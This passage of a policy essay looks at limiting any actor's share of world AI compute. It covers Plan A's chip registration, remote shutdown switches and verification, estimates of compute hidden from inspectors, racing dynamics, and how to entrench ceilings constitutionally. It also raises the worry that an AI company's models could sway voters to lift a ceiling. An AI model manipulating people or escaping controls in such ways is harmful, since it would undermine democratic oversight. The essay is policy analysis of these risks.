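Nobody can measure *c* directly, and it may fall as the leader grows, because a rich actor can buy off potential opponents. Lovett and Pettit's distinction between capable and potential teams helps in estimating it. Countries with a standing pact and a common plan count towards *c*, while those that would have to start negotiating in a crisis mostly don't. Raising *c* can therefore partly substitute for a ceiling. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle-sized powers pool their compute, talent and data to build competitive models together. If such a pool raised *c* from a quarter to a half, the largest safe share would rise from 20 to 33 per cent.

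Collusion between large actors, by contrast, means the limit has to be lower. Allowing for one colluding pair halves it. Two actors at a 20 per cent limit together hold 40 per cent of the world's compute. If the owners of only a quarter of the remaining compute can act together, they have just 15 per cent of the total with which to oppose the pair. At a 33 per cent limit, two colluding actors hold about two-thirds, and everyone else combined can't match them. Simpson and his critics disagree about whether two firms already dominate others before they make a plan, but a regulator would have to allow for the danger either way. The danger matters in practice because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

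### How shares drift

An actor with a safe share of the world's compute today may not stay at that level if it grows faster than everyone else. If an actor with 20 per cent quadruples its compute every year while everyone else doubles theirs, its share will reach 33 per cent after one year, 50 per cent after two and 67 per cent after three. It could do this without buying a rival or breaking any rule, so a limit like the American one on banks, which restricts only growth by merger, would not apply.

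The gap between growth rates in this example is bigger than the gaps so far. Stanford HAI's yearly AI index (2026) reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. If everyone else kept to that pace, an actor that doubled every six months would take three years to go from 20 to about 31 per cent, which is still close to the limit for *c* = 0.5.

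Drift is already happening among companies. The five large owners held 63 per cent of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024, and their share rose by eight percentage points in less than two years. The ratio of their compute to everyone else's grew by roughly 23 per cent a year.

The gap in compute between countries is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. No value of *c* makes 72 per cent safe, because all the other countries together have only 28 per cent. To get down to half of the total, the United States would have to give almost a third of its compute to other countries or scrap about three-fifths of it. The naval treaty made several powers cut their fleets at once, whereas nearly all of these cuts would fall on one country.

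The 72 per cent figure measures where the chips are, not necessarily who controls them. American chips belong mostly to competing companies. The whole 72 per cent would count as one actor's power only if the American government could commandeer them.

The numbers for China are less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records can also miss a lot. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. Nobody has yet counted compute very well, even though it may be the easiest thing to count.

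### Plan A

The most detailed scheme for limiting AI's growth is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, which the group describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported when the plan came out in July. The United States and China would register the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both governments could inspect. They would then raise a common limit on AI capability, pausing in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of top human experts. They would use AI systems at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

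The plan also limits growth through tradable compute permits, which let each country's economy double at most once a year. If every country grew at that rate, their economies would keep the same relative sizes, so the limit would stop any country from pulling further ahead but wouldn't reduce an American lead.

To hold each other to the deal, the two governments would each eventually be able to halt the other's chips remotely. America would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, so that neither country could defend them for long. If the deal collapsed, the owners would destroy their chips before the rival could seize them, and both sides would return to roughly the compute they had at the start.

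The plan is less concerned about cheating than about collapse. Its median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, puts the existing chips that inspectors might miss at 1.5 per cent. A diversion of 0.5 per cent would hardly matter for enforcing a share limit. But 0.5 per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted is about 85,000, more than 5,000 times what the treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored.

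The paper puts the chance that a deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years at about 50 per cent. Breakdown could leave the world worse off than no deal, because if the two countries failed to destroy their new chips, they would resume their race with far more chips than before. The plan also has no voting procedure for disputes about which AI to allow, so the governments would have to bargain, and each could cripple much of the other's economy. A government might well hesitate to give that power to a rival whose next leader could be reckless.

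Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two sides might not sign a deal even if both could verify it. The plan's writers would agree up to a point, since Friedman reports that they individually give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 per cent for the plan or something like it.

One Plan A author gives the world a 95 per cent chance of a great future under a well-run ten-year version of the plan, 50 per cent under an equally long slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. He reasons that a crude cap on compute holds back safety research as well as research that makes AI more powerful. It may also use up the political will for a slowdown before researchers have the kind of AI they most need to study.

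These numbers are one person's guesses, and the comparison favours Plan A by assuming that governments would run it well. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic and puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15 per cent. The reasoning about crude caps is more persuasive than the numbers, but it concerns accidents with AI more than domination. A regulator who only wants to stop one actor from getting too far ahead doesn't need to distinguish one kind of research from another.

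### Open research as a way to even out shares

Plan A relies more on openness than on any share limit to spread power. Companies would have to publish how they train their models but could keep the finished models secret. Any company with enough chips could then build comparable models. Plan A predicts that by 2035 this would produce about ten companies, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leading company's compute, as Alexander reports in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

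If the leader is one of the ten, it could hold at most 31 per cent of their combined compute, and any four of the others could match it. By the formula, this is safe as long as *c* is at least 0.44 among these companies. Openness also removes the adjustment in the last column of the table, because a company can't stay a year ahead in algorithms that everyone can read. Outsiders could also look for secret loyalties in the training process.

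The drawback of openness is that criminals and secret projects can read the research too. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter predicts that somebody will publish an algorithm that can run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on big data centres useless. To reduce this risk, the plan would slow work on algorithms and get most progress from additional chips, which governments can guard. The project still estimates that under full openness, 38 per cent of all progress would leak to secret projects in usable form, compared with 7 per cent under the tightest secrecy. But full openness would give the public about 90 per cent of the information that matters for decisions about safety, while the tightest secrecy would give it almost none.

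Another participant in the discussion would instead restrict the supply of compute, which would also slow improvements in algorithms. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. It would also leave fewer chips available if the deal failed. But scarce chips go to whoever can pay the most or has government connections, so shares of compute would probably become less equal unless the restriction were combined with a ceiling.

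### Surveillance

Many readers of Plan A objected that tracking the world's chips would create a global surveillance state. Alexander replies that governments already regulate ordinary industries this way. Factories that make addictive medicines such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that buy from them, have to register and accept inspections, and most people never notice. AI chips should be easier to track because fewer factories make them. The rules would cover chips like the H100, which costs about $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble secretly.

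He estimates that chip-making, now about as heavily regulated as the average American industry, would move into the most heavily regulated 5 per cent. He also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration imposed several controls on chip sales that aren't in Plan A, including checks on buyers' own customers, and hardly anyone complained.

Schemmel argues that limiting what people hold intrudes less than policing how they use it. That argument works for a share ceiling, which requires little more than a count of chips. An absolute limit on training is more intrusive because inspectors have to know what the chips are being used for, and a ban on research requires them to question scientists about their work.

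Alexander's answer is weaker about the rest of Plan A. To verify how data centres use their chips, the plan would give governments physical access to the centres' traffic, in a world where nearly all work and politics would involve AI. The plan includes a promise that companies won't store consumers' conversations, but its strongest guarantee covers only a tiny part of the world's projected compute. It also bans new open-weight models, which people can download and run on machines they control. Alexander admits that the ban is a real loss of freedom. On privacy, the plan's defenders reply that governments can already demand many of consumers' conversations, and that companies in several countries would compete to protect their customers' privacy. That competition might help people who can choose a foreign provider, but a ruler who wanted to watch dissidents would presumably block foreign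 providers first.

### Racing among equals

A ceiling on shares could make AI itself more dangerous by producing the close race that Cotra worries about, in which companies have less time for safety work. A company six months ahead of its rivals can spend five months checking a new model and still release it first. If it had four equally advanced rivals, it could fall behind by waiting a few weeks. A 20 per cent limit guarantees at least five holders of compute, and the better the limit works, the more evenly matched they are likely to be.

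Plan A responds by limiting everyone's capability as well. If no company may go beyond a common level, none gains by rushing towards it. Open research also makes rushing less profitable, because rivals would quickly copy any breakthrough. But they would copy safety research too, so companies would have less reason to pay for it. Plan A would make up the shortfall with large public subsidies. It also suggests temporary patents that would let a company with a new safety technique release a more capable model than its rivals.

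The reply works as long as the common limit holds, but it gives that limit an even chance of lasting ten years intact. If the limit failed, several equals would race, and no leader would have time to spare. A share limit without a capability limit therefore makes domination by one actor less likely but a careless race more likely. A capability limit without a share limit avoids the race but lets one actor run most of the world's AI. The two limits work better together than either does alone, but are harder to negotiate together.

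### The enforcer's own power

A body that can switch off anyone's data centre has considerable power even if it owns no chips. In Pettit's terms, it can interfere by removing an option, and that option would be very important in an economy that runs on AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence notes that badly designed control of compute could itself invade privacy or concentrate power.

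Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the enforcer would be an executive council that starts with only two members, the United States and China. They concede that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, and that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but it shows only that the council would be better than the worst alternative. People in other countries would have no vote on the council.

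Plan A tries to do without a central enforcer. Each country would regulate its own companies, and open research would let other countries see whether it was doing so. But governments could keep the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it. Alexander worries, for example, that a government could ban open-weight models and never require open research. The plan's answer is that several governments watching one another are still much better than a single ruler, and that critics haven't shown how any other plan would stop governments from becoming authoritarian. Both points are reasonable, but neither gives citizens a way to control the governments.

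The problem is more serious with some actors than with others. A state can enforce a ceiling on a company by requiring approval before the company gets new chips, much as regulators approve bank mergers in advance. The state would need a ceiling too, or it could take over the compute that the companies had to give up.

A head of government is harder to restrain, because the officials who license chips may work for him. Foreign inspectors could tell the world if he secretly built up a huge AI workforce, and under Plan A a rival government could stop the buildup. But that government would be protecting its own interests, and might overlook the persecution of his opponents in return for concessions on other issues.

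Only other states could enforce a ceiling on a *leading state*, and most of them have little means of doing so. Alexander observes that the companies that design and make AI chips are all in the United States, in China or in countries that depend heavily on one of the two. The two governments could therefore easily impose a ceiling on everyone else, who would struggle to impose one on them. China could halt American data centres only if an American government had first agreed to install the switch. A limit on America's share would last only as long as American governments preferred it to an open race. Japan kept to the naval treaty for roughly as long as its own governments had that preference.

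## Should a ceiling be permanent if later majorities may want to lift it?

Japan could leave the naval treaty on two years' notice. A country that limits its own companies or rulers can bind itself more tightly, by writing the limit into its constitution or even barring any later vote on it. But if no vote can lift a ceiling, the people it protects can't decide whether to keep it. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (2005) argues that a sovereign has to avoid both undercommitment and overcommitment, and that a constitution can make the problem worse by entrenching powers the government can never give up.

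### The case for binding later majorities

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitution from two centuries ago should have such power over people alive today, and why a minority of them should be able to block amendments. He answers, as Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, that individuals can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If the voting rules were always open to revision, anyone who disliked a decision could challenge it by demanding different rules. Founders who make the rules hard to change therefore help later generations govern themselves.

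Some limits protect voting more directly, such as a ban on imprisoning the opposition. A majority that did this would be deciding for every later majority too. According to St. John's review, Holmes's later book *Passions and Constraint* treats limits on majorities as ways to protect democracy. A ceiling on AI power would be such a limit if an actor above it could sway elections at will, which is roughly how Icardi sees her limit on wealth. But Holmes's argument gives little support to any particular number, since a country can probably hold a fair election whether the cap is 20 or 25 per cent of the world's compute.

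The usual example of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*, and the social theorist Jon Elster did much to popularise it. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him however much he begs. Kis explains that Ulysses remains in charge of himself because he is lucid when he gives the order, expects to be irrational when he begs, and makes the order so precise that the crew have nothing to decide.

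In most constitutional disputes, people who want to lift a limit have changed their minds without being manipulated. AI may be an exception. A company that answers millions of voters' questions a day and wants the ceiling on its power lifted has a motive and a means to change their minds for them. Voters who expect this have some reason to bind themselves in advance.

Elster has become more doubtful. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster 2000), he quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves ..." He finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. A ceiling on AI would raise the same suspicion, since the second-largest company might well campaign for a cap just above its own size to constrain the largest.

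### The case for leaving every question open

*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, argues that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it during their lives but may not burden it for those who come after. Jefferson calculated from a French mortality table that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every law naturally expires after that time, and that anyone who enforces it longer is relying on force and not on right.

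According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living owe them something for the improvements. A ceiling that had kept a country free of a dominant company for fifty years might be such an improvement. Still, it is hard to see why a debt to the dead would oblige anyone to keep a rule that had stopped working.

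Jefferson would presumably let an AI ceiling lapse after 19 years. But he also listed perpetual monopolies among the things the living may abolish, so he would have objected to a company's inherited dominance as much as to a permanent cap on it.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to entrenching even the rules of democracy. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, he points out that people disagree in good faith about electoral systems, campaign money and the voting age. Entrenching one answer takes a side on everyone's behalf. He imagines that the Queen, tired of politicians' quarrels, imposes a new electoral system on Britain. Even if she chose the right one, the British would have lost something, because the decision was theirs to make. On this view, a ceiling on AI is also open to dispute, and a majority should be free to raise or abolish it.

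Waldron also rejects the comparison with Ulysses, because Ulysses is one man whose judgement fails, whereas a later majority merely disagrees with an earlier one. He adds that Ulysses's crew follow an exact order, while judges have to interpret vague constitutional clauses. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust.

Kis replies that these objections would rule out parliaments too. Members of parliament are a tiny minority of citizens and use their own judgement, yet Waldron accepts that they can govern in the people's name. Kis thinks even perfectly rational people have reason to bind themselves to whichever procedure is more likely to reach correct decisions. Waldron answers that people who disagree about which decisions are correct can't choose a procedure that way. Waldron seems right about most policies, but people probably agree more that the next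 election should be free.

Rothwell (2025) criticises the assumption, shared by both sides, that a commitment is real only if it is self-imposed. If that assumption is wrong, a ceiling may bind the living even though they never agreed to it.

### When the strongest actor shapes the vote

Waldron's argument relies on voters who take part as equals and disagree in good faith. He accepts that the rule against judging one's own case applies when one faction rules on its own interests and excludes the other side. If an AI company could steer enough voters, a vote to lift its ceiling would come close to such a case. But the steering would be hard to prove, since many voters might simply like the company's products. The losers of any vote on a ceiling would be tempted to blame manipulation, and Waldron warns people who lose a vote against assuming that the winners were selfish.

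Voters may also be unable to correct the mistake of lifting a ceiling. Waldron considers a community that votes to abolish a right which some members think essential to democracy. He regards the vote as legitimate because everyone still had the right when they voted. But those members will doubt every later decision, even one to restore the right. Similarly, the vote that lifts a ceiling may be fair, but later votes may be much less so. If voters instead keep a ceiling they don't need, they lose whatever the extra compute would have done for them, but they can usually correct that mistake later.

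A permanent ceiling has its own dangers. Suppose a hostile country builds AI that can shut down power stations, and the only company able to stop it has already reached its ceiling. The government would have to break the constitution or leave its own country undefended.

Permanence can also preserve an unfair distribution of power. Chile's military rulers left behind an electoral system in which the second-placed party list won one of a district's two seats unless the first list got twice as many votes. Changing the system required a four-sevenths vote in both chambers, so the right could block reform until 2015. A treaty that fixed each country's share of compute at today's level would leave the United States with about 72 per cent indefinitely.

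The people who write an unrepealable law may use it against their rivals. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who cites the Book of Daniel for his claim that Persian kings could not repeal established laws. In that story, jealous officials persuade King Darius to sign an irrevocable ban on praying to anyone but him, knowing that Daniel will break it. The king wants to save Daniel but has to throw him to the lions.

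### Clauses that nobody can amend

Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution bars any amendment affecting the principles of human dignity and democracy, or the country's division into federal states. Other amendments need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The drafters knew how little a two-thirds rule had protected the previous republic. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without its consent. By then the Nazis had arrested many Communist members or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the hall during the vote.

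A clause like this would block the most common way around presidential term limits, which was to amend the constitution. But someone still has to interpret it. In 1970 Germany's Constitutional Court considered an amendment that let the state tap people's telephones without ever telling them, and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. Five judges accepted the amendment and three thought it violated Article 79(3). During the clause's first seventy years, the court never used it to strike down an amendment. The clause may have deterred the worst proposals, or none may have come close to passing.

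An unamendable AI ceiling could be vague or precise, and each has a drawback. A ban on "concentrations of AI power that endanger free elections" might stay relevant for decades, but judges would decide what it meant. A cap of 20 per cent of the world's compute would leave them little to interpret. But the right number depends on how good the capped owner's algorithms are compared with those of other owners, and on how many of those others can act together, and both change. It seems better to entrench the principle and leave the number to a law that parliament can change, but not easily.

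### Supermajorities and delays

Hungary has made many laws hard to change. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed with a two-thirds majority for a total of 14 years, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). Molnár (2026), in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*, reports that Fidesz passed several hundred "cardinal" laws, which only a two-thirds majority can change, on subjects including farmland and the central bank. Had Fidesz lost narrowly, the next government would have lacked the votes to change any of them on its own.

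In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to amend the constitution, as n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026) reports. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including years already served, which bars Orbán from returning to the post, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), though Bayer (2026) notes in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* that the limit will apply to Magyar too. The new government also plans to reduce the number of cardinal laws and make two-thirds majorities harder to win.

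The two-thirds rule would have constrained a weak government, but it did not restrain Fidesz while Fidesz had the votes. A similar rule for an AI ceiling would restrain a company's allies in parliament only until they won two-thirds of the seats. It could also make it hard to lower a ceiling that had become too generous. Parliament could avoid this by requiring a two-thirds vote to raise the ceiling and a simple majority to lower it, though a government might then lower it to hurt a company that supported the opposition.

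Waldron does not object to delays, because they slow a majority down without overruling it. New Zealand changed its electoral system through two referendums, with a year or so of public education and debate between them. Waldron thinks a delay is enough to deal with panics, since panics pass. With a similar delay, a government that wanted to lift a ceiling after a frightening cyberattack would have to persuade people again a year later. But a delay does less against an actor whose influence is steady or growing. If the actor's share of compute grew between the two votes, it would be stronger at the second.

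### Expiry dates

Jefferson rejected the objection that laws need not expire because the living can always repeal them. He argued that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal. This is a good argument against old privileges, but it gives little support for putting an expiry date on a ceiling, because the same factions can obstruct renewal. If the ceiling lapses by default, the strongest actor only has to prevent a vote on renewal.

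Frequent renewals increase the risk that a ceiling will lapse. Suppose, for illustration, that each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing. A ceiling that expires every five years needs ten renewals to last beyond 50 years, so it has about a 35 per cent chance of doing so. With Jefferson's 19-year term, it needs only two renewals and has an 81 per cent chance. But a ceiling set as a fixed number would be badly out of date long before 19 years had passed.

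Expiry dates work better on powers than on restraints. Jefferson suggested in his letter that a planned American law on copyrights and inventions should grant exclusive rights for 19 years instead of 14. Patents still expire, now usually after 20 years, and the holder loses the right to exclude competitors without anyone having to vote. Owners can lobby for more time, but they have to win a vote to get it, as they did in 1998 when Congress extended existing copyrights by 20 years.

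For AI, it is better to put an expiry date on exemptions than on the ceiling itself. A government could let a company exceed the ceiling for two years to rescue a bankrupt rival or meet a foreign threat. The company would then have to shed the excess unless a new vote extended the exemption.

### Ostracism in Athens

Athenian citizens voted every year on whether to hold an ostracism. If they voted yes, they met again about two months later and each wrote a name on a piece of broken pottery. Plutarch, in *Life of Aristides*, says the vote was void if fewer than 6,000 people took part. Otherwise the man with the most votes had to leave for ten years, though he kept the income from his property. Brewminate's *Ostracism* gives a stricter rule, also found in an ancient source, under which 6,000 people had to vote against the same man. Athens had at most about 60,000 citizens, so even the milder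 rule required at least about a tenth of them to take part.

Athenians could ostracise someone without proving a crime, and good conduct was no defence. Plutarch tells of a man who couldn't write and asked a stranger to put the name Aristides on his potsherd, not realising that the stranger was Aristides. The man was sick of hearing people call Aristides "the Just", according to Ancient Greek Battles' *Ostracisim in Athens*. Like a hard ceiling, ostracism didn't require wrongdoing, but voters could choose anyone, for any reason, and no fixed level of power triggered it.

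The first man Athens exiled by ostracism was Hipparchos in 487 BC, according to *The Practice of Ostracism at Athens* (2015), and the last was Hyperbolus in about 417. Brewminate counts at least a dozen cases. If the true number is close to that, Athens ostracized someone about once every six years, so the annual vote on whether to do so usually led to nothing. The voters did remove some very powerful men, including the statesman Themistocles and the general Cimon. They could also reverse an exile, as in 480 BC, when Athens recalled Aristides and Xanthippus to help against a Persian invasion, according to the World History Encyclopedia.

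But powerful men could use the vote to exile their rivals. In 443 Pericles, the most powerful man in Athens, used it to remove the second most powerful, his main opponent Thucydides (not the historian). This strengthened Pericles, who led Athens for most of the time until his death in 429. Hyperbolus reportedly hoped to exile either Alcibiades or Nicias, but the two joined forces and had him exiled instead. Some historians doubt this story because the earliest sources don't mention a pact.

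An AI version could go wrong in the same way. Voters who got much of their news from the leading company's models might vote to break up its closest competitor. A fixed limit on shares avoids this because it applies to anyone over it, however popular they are. Ostracism also depended on the exile being weak once the city turned against him. He had ten days to leave, and Athens could manage without him. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries all ran on one company's systems would find it much harder to expel that company.

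The Athenians eventually stopped using ostracism. According to Ancient Greek Battles, this was partly because an ordinary court action had replaced it, which let them act against many politicians a year instead of one.
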